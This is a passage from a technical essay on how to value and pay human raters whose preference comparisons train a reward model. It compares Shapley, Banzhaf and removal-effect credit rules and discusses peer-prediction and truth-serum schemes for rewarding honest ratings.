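| All three | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.139 |

Three raters can join in six orders:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.25 | 0 | −0.111 |
| A, C, B | 0.25 | 0.139 | −0.25 |
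| B, A, C | 0 | 0.25 | −0.111 |
| B, C, A | 0.139 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| C, A, B | 0.75 | 0.139 | −0.75 |
| C, B, A | 0.139 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Average | 0.255 | 0.255 | −0.370 |

The averages sum to 0.139, the improvement from all three raters together. The removal effects, +0.139 each for A and B and −0.111 for C, are the credits the raters get for joining last. The Shapley value also counts the credits for joining earlier, when one report moves the prediction further.

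Almost half of A's value comes from the one order in which A joins right after C and undoes most of the damage. Without C in the pool, A and B would each have a Shapley value of 0.125. Adding C doubles the credit of both good raters, even though it makes the model worse.

The values also depend on the default, which is what the model predicts without data. If the default were 0, C's value would be −0.120 and A's 0.505, while the removal effects would stay the same. A reward model's natural default is to give each response in a comparison a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.693.

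### The axioms as rules for pay

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) lists them as null player, symmetry, linearity and efficiency. Two 2019 papers, one by Jia and colleagues and the other Ghorbani and Zou's *What is your data worth?*, proposed the Shapley value as a fair basis for paying people for training data. Ghorbani and Zou called their version data Shapley.

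Under the null player axiom, a rater whose data never change the score gets no credit, whichever other raters are present. Redundant raters still get some, since each email rater would change the score if the other nine were absent. Effort doesn't count, so a rater could spend a week carefully comparing legal advice and get no credit because neither the comparisons nor anything the model learned from them is relevant to the test set.

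Under symmetry, two raters earn the same if they would change the score equally in every coalition, regardless of seniority or hours worked. Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, object that someone who submits an exact copy of a dataset would then get half its value. They propose averaging only over orders in which earlier contributors precede later ones. If A rated before B, A would get the whole 0.25 and B nothing. That seems right if B copied A, but unfair if B reached the same answer independently, since independent agreement is some evidence that the answer is correct. Both cases produce the same training data, so no rule based on v alone can distinguish them.

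Linearity means that a rater's values on two tests add up to the rater's value on the combined test. A company can therefore calculate what each rater contributed to answers about medicines and to answers about emails, and pay for the two separately. Linearity suits test loss, which is a sum over test examples. It is less useful if the company's goal is not a sum, such as a model that passes a minimum standard on every topic.

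Efficiency here means that the values must sum to the improvement from the whole pool. A company could divide a fixed budget in proportion to the values and have nothing left over. Removal effects lack this property. For the three raters, they sum to 0.167, while the improvement is 0.139. For A and B alone, they sum to zero, while the improvement is 0.25.

Removal effects violate only one of the four axioms, efficiency. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, show that a family of rules called semivalues satisfies the other three. Removal effects belong to this family. Ghorbani and Zou list only those three axioms as conditions for equitable pay, and they wrongly state that removal effects fail them and that only data Shapley, multiplied by any constant, satisfies them. The case for preferring the Shapley value to other semivalues therefore depends on full pay-out.

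Kwon and Zou consider that axiom inessential. A test score is not an amount of money, and multiplying every value by ten would leave the ranking of contributors unchanged. This argument is good for finding bad data but weaker for dividing a budget.

Full pay-out creates two other problems for setting pay. First, it credits the raters with the entire improvement, although engineers and computing power also contributed. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) deals with this by also assigning a value to the analysts who provide the computation. Second, the sum includes negative values. A and B together are owed 0.509 for an improvement of 0.139, so C would have to pay the difference of 0.370, and few employers could charge a rater for bad ratings. A company that paid A and B in full and C nothing would spend 3.7 times what the improvement was worth.

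### Choosing the rater as the unit

Ghorbani and Zou allow a contributor to be a single labelled example or a whole set of them, so each rater can count as one player. They tried this on medical records from 22 health centres in the UK, valuing each centre's contribution to models that predicted three kinds of cancer. For colon cancer, Nottingham's value was clearly negative. They hypothesize that its patients were unusual. Age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the full dataset, but Nottingham's healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly in age. The centre's records could have made the model worse even if they were accurate.

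Each rater's credit depends on whether the players are comparisons or raters. Suppose one comparison on a topic adds 0.10 to the model's value and further comparisons on it add nothing. Rater X supplied nine such comparisons and Y supplied one. If each comparison is a player, each is worth 0.01, so X gets 0.09 and Y gets 0.01. If each rater is a player, X and Y are equally likely to come first, so they get 0.05 each. The first scheme rewards volume. Under the second, X could get more credit by registering under several names.

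A list of Shapley values is also a poor guide to which raters to keep. If ten topics are equally valuable and each has the same large number of interchangeable raters, every rater has the same Shapley value. Picking ten raters by Shapley value is then the same as picking ten at random, which Bai and Zhi show would cover only about 6.5 topics on average. Choosing raters one at a time, each for what they add to those already chosen, would cover all ten. In an experiment with real data, the ten examples with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 of 10 groups, while choosing examples one at a time in this way covered 9.7.

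### Estimating the values with fewer training runs

An exact calculation requires v for every coalition, and n raters form 2ⁿ coalitions. Computing v for each one would normally take a training run. Three raters form eight coalitions, 22 health centres form about 4.2 million, and for 380 crowdworkers the number of coalitions has 115 digits.

Permutation sampling replaces the average over all orders with an average over a random sample. The company draws an order, retrains after adding each rater, records the changes in score, and repeats with a new order. With 380 raters, 100 orders would take 38,000 training runs. Ghorbani and Zou reduce this number by stopping partway through an order, once the score is within a chosen tolerance of the full-data score. They credit every later rater in that order with zero. This saves the most computation where contributions are smallest, but it can miss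 small effects.

Jia and colleagues proposed an alternative based on group testing, the laboratory practice of testing pooled samples instead of individual ones. The company scores random groups of raters and uses each score to estimate the differences in value between many pairs of raters. For a given accuracy with n raters, the number of training runs is roughly proportional to n(log n)², compared with n² log n for permutation sampling. However, *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) reports that several studies found no clear advantage in practice. A group helps to compare two raters only if it contains exactly one of them, and with 380 raters, about 15% of groups do so for any given pair.

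For one simple type of model, exact values take almost no computation. A nearest-neighbour model gives a new item the label of the most similar training example, or the majority label among the K most similar. With K = 1, sort the n training examples by their distance from a test item, and let m be 1 for an example whose label matches the test label and 0 otherwise. The farthest example has a value of m/n. Working inwards, each example's value follows from that of the next one out:

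φ(i) = φ(i+1) + [m(i) − m(i+1)] / i

The formula is short because swapping two adjacent examples changes the prediction only when no closer example is present. If three examples, from nearest to farthest, have right, wrong and right labels, their values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3, which sum to 1, the score for a correct prediction. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* reports tests on up to ten million data points. *Local Shapley* (2026) extends part of the idea to other models by counting only the training examples that matter to a given test item, which reduces the number of coalitions.

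A company could turn each preference comparison into a vector and apply the nearest-neighbour formula, with a nearest-neighbour model standing in for its reward model. The resulting values would measure raters' contributions to the stand-in. As with influence estimates that ignore curvature, raters would get credit for matching the test set's answers on similar items.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by dividing up the credit for each training step. Each step uses a small batch of examples, and the utility of any subset of the batch is how much the test loss would have fallen if the step had used only that subset. One step changes the model so little that a simple approximation to this utility function is accurate, and the approximation's Shapley values have a closed form. An example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values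 over all steps.

In the first-order approximation, an example's credit is its TracIn score, η g(test)·g, where η is the learning rate and g the example's gradient. This treats every example's effect as independent of the rest of the batch, so it does not divide credit between duplicates. The second-order approximation subtracts an interaction term, in which H is the curvature of the test loss:

credit = η g(test)·g − (η²/2) gᵀ H (the sum of all gradients in the batch)

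Suppose a model that predicts 0.5 takes one step on the reports of A and B, both 1, with a learning rate of 0.25. The gradients of both reports and of the test loss are −1, and H is 2. The step moves the prediction to 1 and removes the whole loss of 0.25. The first-order credits are 0.25 each, so they add up to twice the actual reduction in loss. Subtracting the interaction term of 0.125 from each gives second-order credits of 0.125, the same as the Shapley values for the pool without C.

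Because the second-order formula splits each interaction equally between the two examples involved, a rater's item credits add up to the credit the rater would get as a single player in that step. But the formula captures only interactions within a batch. If A's and B's reports fell in different batches, the earlier one would usually get more credit, because the model would have had more left to learn at that point.

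Wang and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2, on a large text collection. Calculating first-order values added very little to the training time, while calculating second-order values roughly doubled it. About 16% of the text samples had negative second-order values, and a model trained without them needed around 25% fewer steps to reach a given test loss. The method requires a test set before training starts. Its fast calculation also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the gradients. Like MAGIC's values, these describe a single run, so they have the same drawback for setting pay.

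### Noise and other ways to weight coalitions

The Shapley formula can also be written as an average of averages. It takes a rater's average contribution to coalitions of each size, then averages those results, giving every size equal weight. Rater A adds 0.25 alone, 0.375 on average when joining one other rater, and 0.139 when joining two, and the mean of these is 0.255.

Kwon and Zou question the equal weights because contributions to large coalitions are small and hard to distinguish from noise. This noise comes from which other examples happen to be in the coalition. They mislabelled 10% of the examples in training sets of 200. The mislabelled examples clearly contributed less than the correct ones to small coalitions, but in coalitions of more than about 150 the difference was no longer detectable on any of four datasets.

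Beta Shapley therefore drops the requirement that the raters' values add up to the total value, and adds two parameters that shift weight towards small or large coalitions. Beta(1,1) is the ordinary Shapley value, and Beta(4,1) favours small coalitions. As the second parameter increases, the values approach removal effects, which put all the weight on the full pool.

Randomness in training adds to the noise. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, valued images from a standard photo dataset five times, changing only the random seed used in training. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for removal effects and 0.038 for Shapley values, so the rankings were almost unrelated. Averaging many training runs per coalition would fix this, but it multiplies the computation required.

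They recommend the Banzhaf value instead, which gives every coalition the same weight and had a rank correlation of 0.856. To explain the difference, they define a safety margin, the largest disturbance to the coalitions' scores that is guaranteed not to reverse the order of any two clearly different contributors. If τ is the smallest difference that counts as clear, the margin with 20 contributors is τ for removal effects, about 13τ for Shapley values and 512τ for Banzhaf values. Noise reverses a ranking most easily through coalitions with a large weight, and the Banzhaf value has none. The 512τ margin is smaller than it looks, because it measures the combined disturbance to about a million scores and corresponds to an error of τ/2 in each.

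Banzhaf values are also easy to estimate. The company trains models on random groups of raters, including each rater with probability one half. A rater's estimated value is the average score of the groups with that rater minus the average score of the groups without them, so every training run contributes to every rater's estimate. If scores vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.01, 1,000 runs give each estimate a standard error of about 0.0006, whether there are 20 raters or 380. Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue allows this method.

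A stable ranking can still be inaccurate. In a test of finding mislabelled examples, the Banzhaf value did best on six of 13 datasets and the Shapley value on three. On one of those three, a fraud dataset, the Shapley value scored 0.65 and the Banzhaf value 0.47, where 1 is perfect.

For pay, the larger problem is what happens to totals. This table applies four rules to the three raters and to the ten interchangeable email raters:

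| Rule | A and B, each | C | Sum (improvement: 0.139) | Ten email raters together (improvement: 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | +0.139 | −0.111 | +0.167 | 0 |
| Shapley | +0.255 | −0.370 | +0.139 | 0.100 |
| Banzhaf | +0.285 | −0.340 | +0.229 | 0.002 |
| Beta(4,1) | +0.276 | −0.574 | −0.022 | 0.308 |

An email rater earns Banzhaf credit only in coalitions that contain none of the other nine, which is one coalition in 512. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) lists an advantage over removal effects, which is that most Banzhaf values remain non-zero after duplication. With ten identical raters, though, the Banzhaf value gives each rater almost no credit, which is close to the fault that the Shapley value was meant to fix.

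Beta(4,1), by contrast, pays the ten raters three times what their topic is worth. It also gives so much weight to C's effect when C joins first that the values of A, B and C add up to a negative number, even though the three together improved the model. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) warns that rare coalitions can cause large jumps in value, and that giving more weight to certain coalition sizes can amplify these jumps. A company could rescale either set of values to fit its budget, but the split of credit between duplicated and unique work would still be wrong.

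### Shapley values in large pools

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, studied what happens to the value of one contributor's whole dataset as more contributors join. They assume that the other contributors are independent draws from one population, and that the score depends smoothly on the average features of the pooled data. Under these assumptions the Shapley value approaches a simple expression:

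Shapley value ≈ size × signal × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n−1)) / n

Size is the amount of data the contributor supplies relative to the average. Signal is how much the score would change if the pool's mix of data shifted slightly towards this contributor's. When the contributor joins k others, their data make up roughly size/k of the total, so the score changes by about size × signal / k. Averaging over every possible k means adding up the fractions 1/k, whose sum grows like log n, and dividing by n. The value therefore shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

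The removal effect is the term for k = n − 1, so in a large pool it is about size × signal / n. Under these assumptions, the two measures rank contributors with clearly non-zero signals similarly, but Shapley values are larger in magnitude. In the earlier pool of 300 raters, each of the 200 who report 1 has a removal effect of 0.0007 and a Shapley value of 0.0057. Each of the 100 who report 0 has a removal effect of −0.0015 and a Shapley value of −0.0101.

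A rater whose data resemble the pool's average has a signal of zero, however accurate the ratings are. Raters get credit for differing from the pool in a direction that improves results on the test set. Weighted by size, the signals average to zero across the population, so the main part of the Shapley value is zero-sum, as influence estimates are. Full pay-out still holds, because the approximation omits a small remainder for each contributor, and these remainders add up to the whole improvement. In the pool of 300, the raters who report 1 are owed 1.15 in total and those who report 0 owe 1.01, for an improvement of 0.139. A company that could not collect from the second group would pay about eight times what the improvement was worth, compared with 3.7 times in the pool of three.

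Shapley values shrink as the pool grows, so a seemingly small estimation error can be as large as the value itself. With 3,500 contributors, (log n)/n is only 0.0023. Tamine and colleagues prove that permutation sampling achieves a small relative error if the number of sampled orders grows faster than (n/log n)².

They tested the approximation on artificial data with 50 to 3,500 contributors, and three standard estimators agreed with it more closely as the pool grew. The test favoured the approximation because they chose a contributor of the most unusual type and a score that responded to exactly that difference. They also had no exact Shapley values for comparison. The assumptions exclude any benefit from quantity alone, since two pools with the same average features get the same score whatever their size. A real reward model usually improves with more data of the same kind, so typical raters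 would get some credit that the approximation leaves out.

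## When pay by effect rewards correct, popular or easily learned feedback

Whether pay rewards correct feedback depends largely on who supplied the test answers. This is true of removal effects, influence estimates and Shapley values, although they divide credit differently. Richardson and colleagues proposed paying people in proportion to influence, and worked out what happens when the test answers come from a trusted source and when they come from the contributors themselves.

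### Why honest reporting can pay

In their setting, a company trains a linear regression, and each contributor either puts effort into observing a data point or makes one up, which takes no effort. The company pays a constant multiple of the removal effect, high enough to compensate for the effort. Contributors care only about their pay minus their effort, not about what the model predicts.

Richardson and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, meaning that no contributor expects to gain by doing anything else if everyone else is honest. Contributors cannot change what the test loss would be without their report, so they earn most by minimizing the loss with it. If they believe their observation is right on average and know nothing else about the true pattern, they can do no better than to report what they saw.

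The first condition concerns what contributors believe about their errors, and those beliefs may be false. Raters fooled by fluent prose also think they are right on average, so the theorem predicts that they will honestly report the wrong answer. The second condition is hard to meet in a long-running rating job. Someone who has done 5,000 comparisons usually has some idea of which answers the company's tests favour, and could give those instead of their own judgement.

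Trusted test answers make the result stronger. Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2020) show in *Budget-bounded Incentives for Federated Learning* that each contributor then does best by either reporting honestly or dropping out, whatever the others do. Someone who has observed nothing and knows nothing about the model expects an invented report to have zero effect on average, so with a tiny fixed deduction from their pay, they expect to lose money by inventing reports. The proof also requires contributors to believe that one more true data point will not make the model worse on average. If contributors also supply the test data, honesty is again only an equilibrium, unless the company knows that some minimum fraction of the test data is truthful.

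### Careful raters against a rule of thumb

The 2019 paper also considers a mixed pool. Suppose a share p of the reports are truthful and the rest follow a heuristic, such as always favouring the longer response. Both kinds of report cover the same kinds of items. Let r be the average squared gap between the predictions of a model trained only on the truthful reports and those of a model trained only on the heuristic ones. In linear regression, training on the mixture gives a weighted average of these two models, with weight 1 − p on the heuristic one.

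If the company has an independent test set of truthful answers, the test loss is

R22 + (1 − p)² r

where R22 is the irreducible error of truthful reports, the part that even a model trained only on such reports could not predict. With n reports in total, one more truthful report raises p by about (1 − p)/n, and one more heuristic report lowers it by about p/n. Multiplying these changes by the slope of the loss gives the pay for each report:

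truthful: 2r(1 − p)²/n  heuristic: −2rp(1 − p)/n

If only 30% of 1,000 reports are truthful and r = 1, a truthful report earns 0.00098 and a heuristic one loses 0.00042. With a trusted test set, pay by effect can therefore reward careful raters for correct feedback that is unpopular. The 300 truthful reports earn 0.294 in total and the 700 heuristic ones lose the same amount, so pay is zero-sum here too.

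The incentive to report truthfully shrinks as more raters do so. The difference between the two payments is 2r(1 − p)/n, which is 0.0014 when 30% of reports are truthful, 0.0002 when 90% are, and zero when all of them are. At that point only a second-order effect remains. Ignoring random noise in the reports, a single heuristic report among 999 truthful ones raises the loss by r/n², or 0.000001. To make a truthful report worth one cent more than a heuristic one, the company would have to pay about $7 per unit of loss when 30% of reports are truthful, and about $10,000 when all the other reports are. The equilibrium result assumes that everyone else is honest, which is when the reward for honesty is smallest.

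### When the raters also supply the test answers

Many companies have no independent test set and hold out a sample of the raters' own reports instead. A share p of the test answers is then truthful and the rest are heuristic. Write R11 for the irreducible error of heuristic reports. The model's loss on truthful test answers is R22 + (1 − p)² r, as before, and its loss on heuristic ones is R11 + p² r. Weighting each by its share of the test set and simplifying gives

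test loss = pR22 + (1 − p)R11 + p(1 − p)r

The slope of this expression with respect to p is R22 − R11 + (1 − 2p)r. Multiplying it by the same small changes in p as before, and reversing the sign because a fall in loss earns pay, gives

truthful: (1 − p)/n × [R11 − R22 + (2p − 1)r]

heuristic: −p/n × [R11 − R22 + (2p − 1)r]

Truthful reports earn more only if the bracket is positive, which requires

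p > 1/2 + (R22 − R11)/(2r)

Richardson and colleagues reach the same condition, although two of their intermediate lines have the signs of R11 and R22 reversed.

The share p measures how popular the truthful answers are. If both kinds of report are equally noisy, truthful raters need a simple majority. The second term measures how learnable the answers are. A model can reproduce a rule like "longer is better" perfectly, so R11 might be 0. Careful judgements depend on many things that the model has no access to, so R22 might be 0.4. With r = 1, truthful reports must make up more than 70% of the total. At 65% they are a clear majority, yet each one earns −0.000035 while each heuristic report earns +0.000065. If the heuristic reports were noisier by the same margin, 30% would be enough. If the gap in errors exceeds r, no share of truthful reports is high enough.

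When r is small, the model learns nearly the same thing from both groups, and when r is zero it learns exactly the same thing. An r of zero could occur if careful raters reward correct doses but nothing in the model's inputs reveals which doses are correct. Both kinds of report would then earn nothing on an independent test set. On a test set made of the raters' reports, the less noisy kind would earn more, however rare it was. A rater could exploit this by copying the predictions of a model already trained on honest reports. The copies would teach the same pattern without noise, so they would earn more than the honest reports used to train that model.

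These formulas are exact only for squared loss and linear regression. A reward model trained on preference comparisons has no such simple threshold, but the same two pressures apply because common patterns dominate its test set and regular patterns are easier to predict.

In the formula for the mixed test set, the mix of test answers changes with the reports. One more length-based report adds to the training data and also makes the test slightly easier, because a slightly larger share of the test answers then follows a predictable rule. Easily learned feedback has an advantage only because of this shift. If the company fixed the test set beforehand with the same mix as the training reports, R11 and R22 would drop out of the calculation. Both groups would then earn zero to first order, because the model would already be the best fit to that mix, and their pay would depend on second-order effects.

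### Six test sets for the same three raters

A, B and C from the earlier example make these second-order effects visible. A and B report 1, C reports 0, and the model predicts their mean, 2/3. The table gives exact removal effects under different test sets:

| Test answers | A and B, each | C |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's answer of 1 | +0.139 | −0.111 |
| An expert's answer of 0 | −0.194 | +0.556 |
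| The raters' majority vote, 1 | +0.139 | −0.111 |
| All three raw ratings, fixed in advance | +0.028 | +0.111 |
| All three raw ratings, but a removed rater's rating also leaves the test set | +0.028 | −0.222 |
| The other two raters' ratings only | −0.028 | −0.111 |

As in the pharmacist's case, an expert's answer pays whoever agrees with the expert, and majority-vote labels always pay the majority.

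With a fixed test set of all the raw ratings, C earns four times as much as A or B, whether or not C is right. The mean of the three ratings is the best possible prediction for those ratings, so removing any rater increases the loss by the square of the distance the prediction moves. It moves by 1/6 without A and by 1/3 without C. The signed effect is therefore a form of unsigned effect here, because it depends only on how far removing a rater moves the prediction.

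If the company removes C's rating from the test set when it removes C, the sign of C's measured effect flips. The two remaining ratings agree perfectly, so the loss falls to zero and the company concludes that C did harm. The formula above uses this version, which favours the majority because A and B make up more than half of the pool. Scoring each rater only on the other raters' answers gives the same amounts as the fixed test set but with the signs reversed, so every rater gets a negative score and the rater who differs most gets the lowest.

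C can be the best-paid rater or the worst-paid, depending only on whether the company drops a rater's ratings from the test set as well as from the training data. A company might regard some of these choices, especially this one, as technical details.

### Paying raters for what their data share

A company with no trusted answers can still compare raters with one another. If it pays two raters whenever they agree, a pharmacist who expects most colleagues to pick the fluent answer earns more by picking it too. Peer prediction researchers look for subtler payment rules, under which a rater does best by reporting honestly if the others also report honestly.

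Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, apply the idea to whole datasets. They want to avoid test sets partly because a biased one gives people a reason to bias their data towards it. Their rule scores a rater by how strongly the rater's data and everyone else's point to the same conclusion about some unknown θ:

score = log of the sum over θ of p(θ given the rater's data) × p(θ given the others' data) / p(θ)

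Suppose θ is the better of two responses, each is equally likely in advance to be better, and every rater is right 80% of the time. Two raters who agree score log(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 each, and two who disagree score log(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 each. An honest rater agrees with an honest peer 68% of the time and so scores 0.07 on average. A rater who reports the opposite of what they think scores −0.21 on average against the same peer.

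The expected score equals the mutual information between the two datasets, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Distorting one dataset cannot make it more informative about the other, so honest reporting is always an equilibrium. The company then rescales the scores so that payments are never negative and fit its budget.

The proof assumes that the raters' datasets are independent given θ, so their errors are unrelated. But in the medicine example, four of the five raters make the same error. If the company assumes that each rater is right 80% of the time and errs independently, it will take the four agreeing votes as overwhelming evidence. The pharmacist then scores −0.90 and each of the other four scores +0.42.

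Chen, Shen and Zheng acknowledge that independence will not hold for every choice of θ, and advise the company to include in θ everything else that the datasets have in common, or to remove it from the data. For instance, the company could add the strength of the raters' taste for fluent prose to θ. Honest reporting would again be an equilibrium, but the score would reward all shared information, whether about doses or the taste for fluency. They also do not guarantee that more accurate data will earn more. Because payments are never negative, someone with no real data can still earn something by submitting fake data.

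Other schemes deal directly with rankings and comparisons. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying a rater for each pair of items that the rater and a randomly chosen peer put in the same order. If the peer is honest, no strategy gives the rater a better chance of reaching any given payment than honest reporting. This guarantee, called stochastic dominance, is useful to a company that pays a bonus for scores above a threshold, because it holds even when pay does not rise in proportion to the score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) proposed the guarantee as a standard and found that no mechanism at the time met it without strong assumptions.

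Chen, Feng and colleagues assume that the items are interchangeable before anyone evaluates them, and that raters see independent signals that are more likely to put two items in the right order than the wrong one. Under these assumptions, an honest comparison is more likely to match a peer's than to contradict it, even given everything else the rater knows, so paying for agreement rewards honesty. The assumptions don't hold for a pharmacist who knows that most colleagues will choose a wrong answer because it is fluent. That pharmacist earns more by agreeing with them.

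*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) needs only one comparison from each rater, and makes honesty a strict equilibrium if comparisons satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Roughly, this means that if people tend to prefer the first response to the second and the second to the third, they must prefer the first to the third at least as strongly as either of those preferences. A shared taste for fluency doesn't violate this condition, since raters who rank everything by fluency are consistent. The scheme would then elicit the raters' honest preferences, which is useful if the goal is to learn what they prefer, but not if it is to learn which response gives the right dose.

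Many peer-prediction results also assume that all participants start from the same beliefs. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, calls this assumption the biggest barrier to practical use and proves that a sufficiently large and diverse pool of participants makes it unnecessary. Human raters would also have to differ in the mistakes they make, because a thousand people from fifty countries who all lack medical training may still accept the same wrong answer.

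### Cheap cues that everyone can see

Raters may share an error because they all took the same shortcut. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) analyse students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or glance at its length and formatting. Glancing takes no effort, and everyone who glances sees the same thing.

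A common refinement of peer prediction pays a bonus when two raters agree on the same item and subtracts a penalty when one rater's answer matches the other's answer on a different item. The penalty removes the reward for always giving the same reply, but raters are still rewarded for following a shared cue, such as response length. Careful raters who are right 80% of the time agree on 68% of comparisons, and their answers on different comparisons match half the time by chance, so they average 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Raters who all pick the longer response agree every time and average 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, with much less work.

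Gao and colleagues prove that the problem affects every scheme that relies only on the raters' reports and works without advance knowledge of how those reports are distributed. No such scheme can guarantee that honest effort is the equilibrium in which everyone earns the most, because it cannot distinguish the signal the company wants from another that raters also share. Evidence on how people respond is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they settled on uninformative answers.

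If the company can observe the cue, it can correct for it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, do this for raters who copy answers from a language model. The company has a model answer the same questions and picks the penalty question only from those where the model gave the same answer as on the bonus question. A rater who always copies the model then matches a peer as often on the penalty question as on the bonus question, and so earns zero on average. A careful rater still earns money for agreement with other raters that the model's answers do not explain.

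Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the conditions for this on two datasets of subjective labels with five language models. When the company and the cheating raters used the same model, people's answers still correlated more strongly with one another than the copied answers did. This difference is enough to catch raters who copy some answers outright or reply at random. But some correlation between the models' answers remained, so the method does not protect against every way of blending one's own judgement with a model's. They say that catching such blends may require substantial checking against known answers.

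The same correction should work for any cue the company can compute, such as which response is longer. If it could also measure fluency, the four raters who followed fluency would average zero, which is an improvement. But the pharmacist would also average zero when paired with any of them, because their answers reflect nothing beyond fluency that the pharmacist's could match. The pharmacist would earn money for those answers only if another rater also judged doses carefully.

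### Answers that are more popular than people expect

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, is better suited to a lone expert. Each rater gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The scheme rewards accurate predictions and scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share of the vote to its predicted share. An answer earns a bonus if it is more popular than the raters predicted, even if few of them chose it.

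Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, explain why surprising popularity can indicate the correct answer. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people say yes in the actual world, and 90% would say yes in a world where Philadelphia was the capital. People who know these two rates, but not which world they live in, will predict a figure between the two. The actual 60% is lower than that prediction, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular.

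In the earlier example, four raters chose the fluent answer with the wrong dose and a pharmacist chose the plain one. Suppose each of the four predicts that 95% of people will choose the fluent answer, while the pharmacist, who knows how common the mistake is, predicts 80%. The simple average of the predictions is 92% for the fluent answer and 8% for the plain one, but the actual shares are 80% and 20%. The fluent answer therefore scores log(0.80/0.92) = −0.14 and the plain one log(0.20/0.08) = +0.92. The pharmacist scores higher, without an expert to confirm the dose, because the pharmacist foresaw the others' mistake, while they expected almost no disagreement.

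Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular answer on 490 yes-or-no items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Choosing it produced 21.3% fewer errors than following the majority vote. The art items show how a majority of competent people can be wrong. Expensive paintings are rare, so each professional leans towards a low price, and a majority vote counts that same caution again for each person. For a painting worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a painting expensive from 50% to about 25%.

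The gain varied a lot by topic. It was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The general knowledge study was the only one that recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. On 81% of its questions, respondents predicted a split between 40–60 and 60–40, which left little room to overturn a majority. If paid raters comparing responses make predictions that are similarly close to even, the method will seldom pick a different answer from a majority vote.

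It also needs a minority that knows the right answer. If all five raters miss the wrong dose, their answers and predictions won't reveal the error. The method can even select a minority's mistake. Suppose one rater in five has read a false warning about the correct dose, and the others, who haven't seen it, expect near-unanimous agreement. The false answer is then the surprisingly popular one. Prelec and colleagues accept this limit, since they promise only the answer that best fits the available evidence, which may be misleading. Gao and colleagues also point out a practical difficulty, which is that the original truth serum guarantees an honest equilibrium only with infinitely many respondents, while a typical preference comparison has a handful at most.

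The truth serum scores answers rather than effects on a model, but a company could measure effects using surprisingly popular answers as test labels. If C's answer of 0 were the surprisingly popular one, C's removal effect would be +0.556, the same as if an expert had confirmed the answer.

### Honest data and Shapley values together

The methods so far either divide credit fairly or give people a reason to be honest. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, prove that one mechanism can do both. It is closer to pay by effect than peer prediction is. The company trains a Bayesian model, which gives a probability for every possible test answer, and measures a coalition's value by how much its data raise the log-probability of the actual test answers:

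v(coalition) = log p(test answers given the coalition's data) − log p(test answers)

Each contributor then earns their Shapley value. Raw accuracy would be a weaker basis for pay, because it misses changes in the model's probabilities that leave its most likely answer the same. The log-probability also penalises false confidence. Submitting the same data three times is therefore usually a bad idea, because it makes the model's probabilities more extreme than the evidence warrants, which sharply lowers the score on wrong answers.

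With only two contributors, the mutual-information rule of Chen, Shen and Zheng always pays both the same, because mutual information is symmetric. Shapley values fix this weakness. Sim and colleagues give an example in which their mechanism values a contributor with 400 data points at 0.098 and one with 300 at 0.066.

Honest submission is an equilibrium if the test answers stay hidden and everyone accepts the company's statistical model, believes that the test answers follow it, and expects the others to be honest. To test how much these conditions matter, Sim and colleagues compared an honest contributor with one who withheld half the data, added noise, duplicated data or inserted mislabelled examples. The tasks included predicting heart disease and the output of a power plant. The honest contributor earned the most when the test answers were clean. As the researchers added noise to the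 test answers, contributors who withheld data or submitted noisy data sometimes earned more, because a model trained on such data was less certain and so was penalised less for getting the corrupted answers wrong.

A company with no test set can still use a version of the mechanism by splitting each contributor's data into a training part and a test part, then scoring each contributor on the others' test parts. A contributor's own test part doesn't count towards their pay, because they could otherwise raise their score by making their training part predict it.

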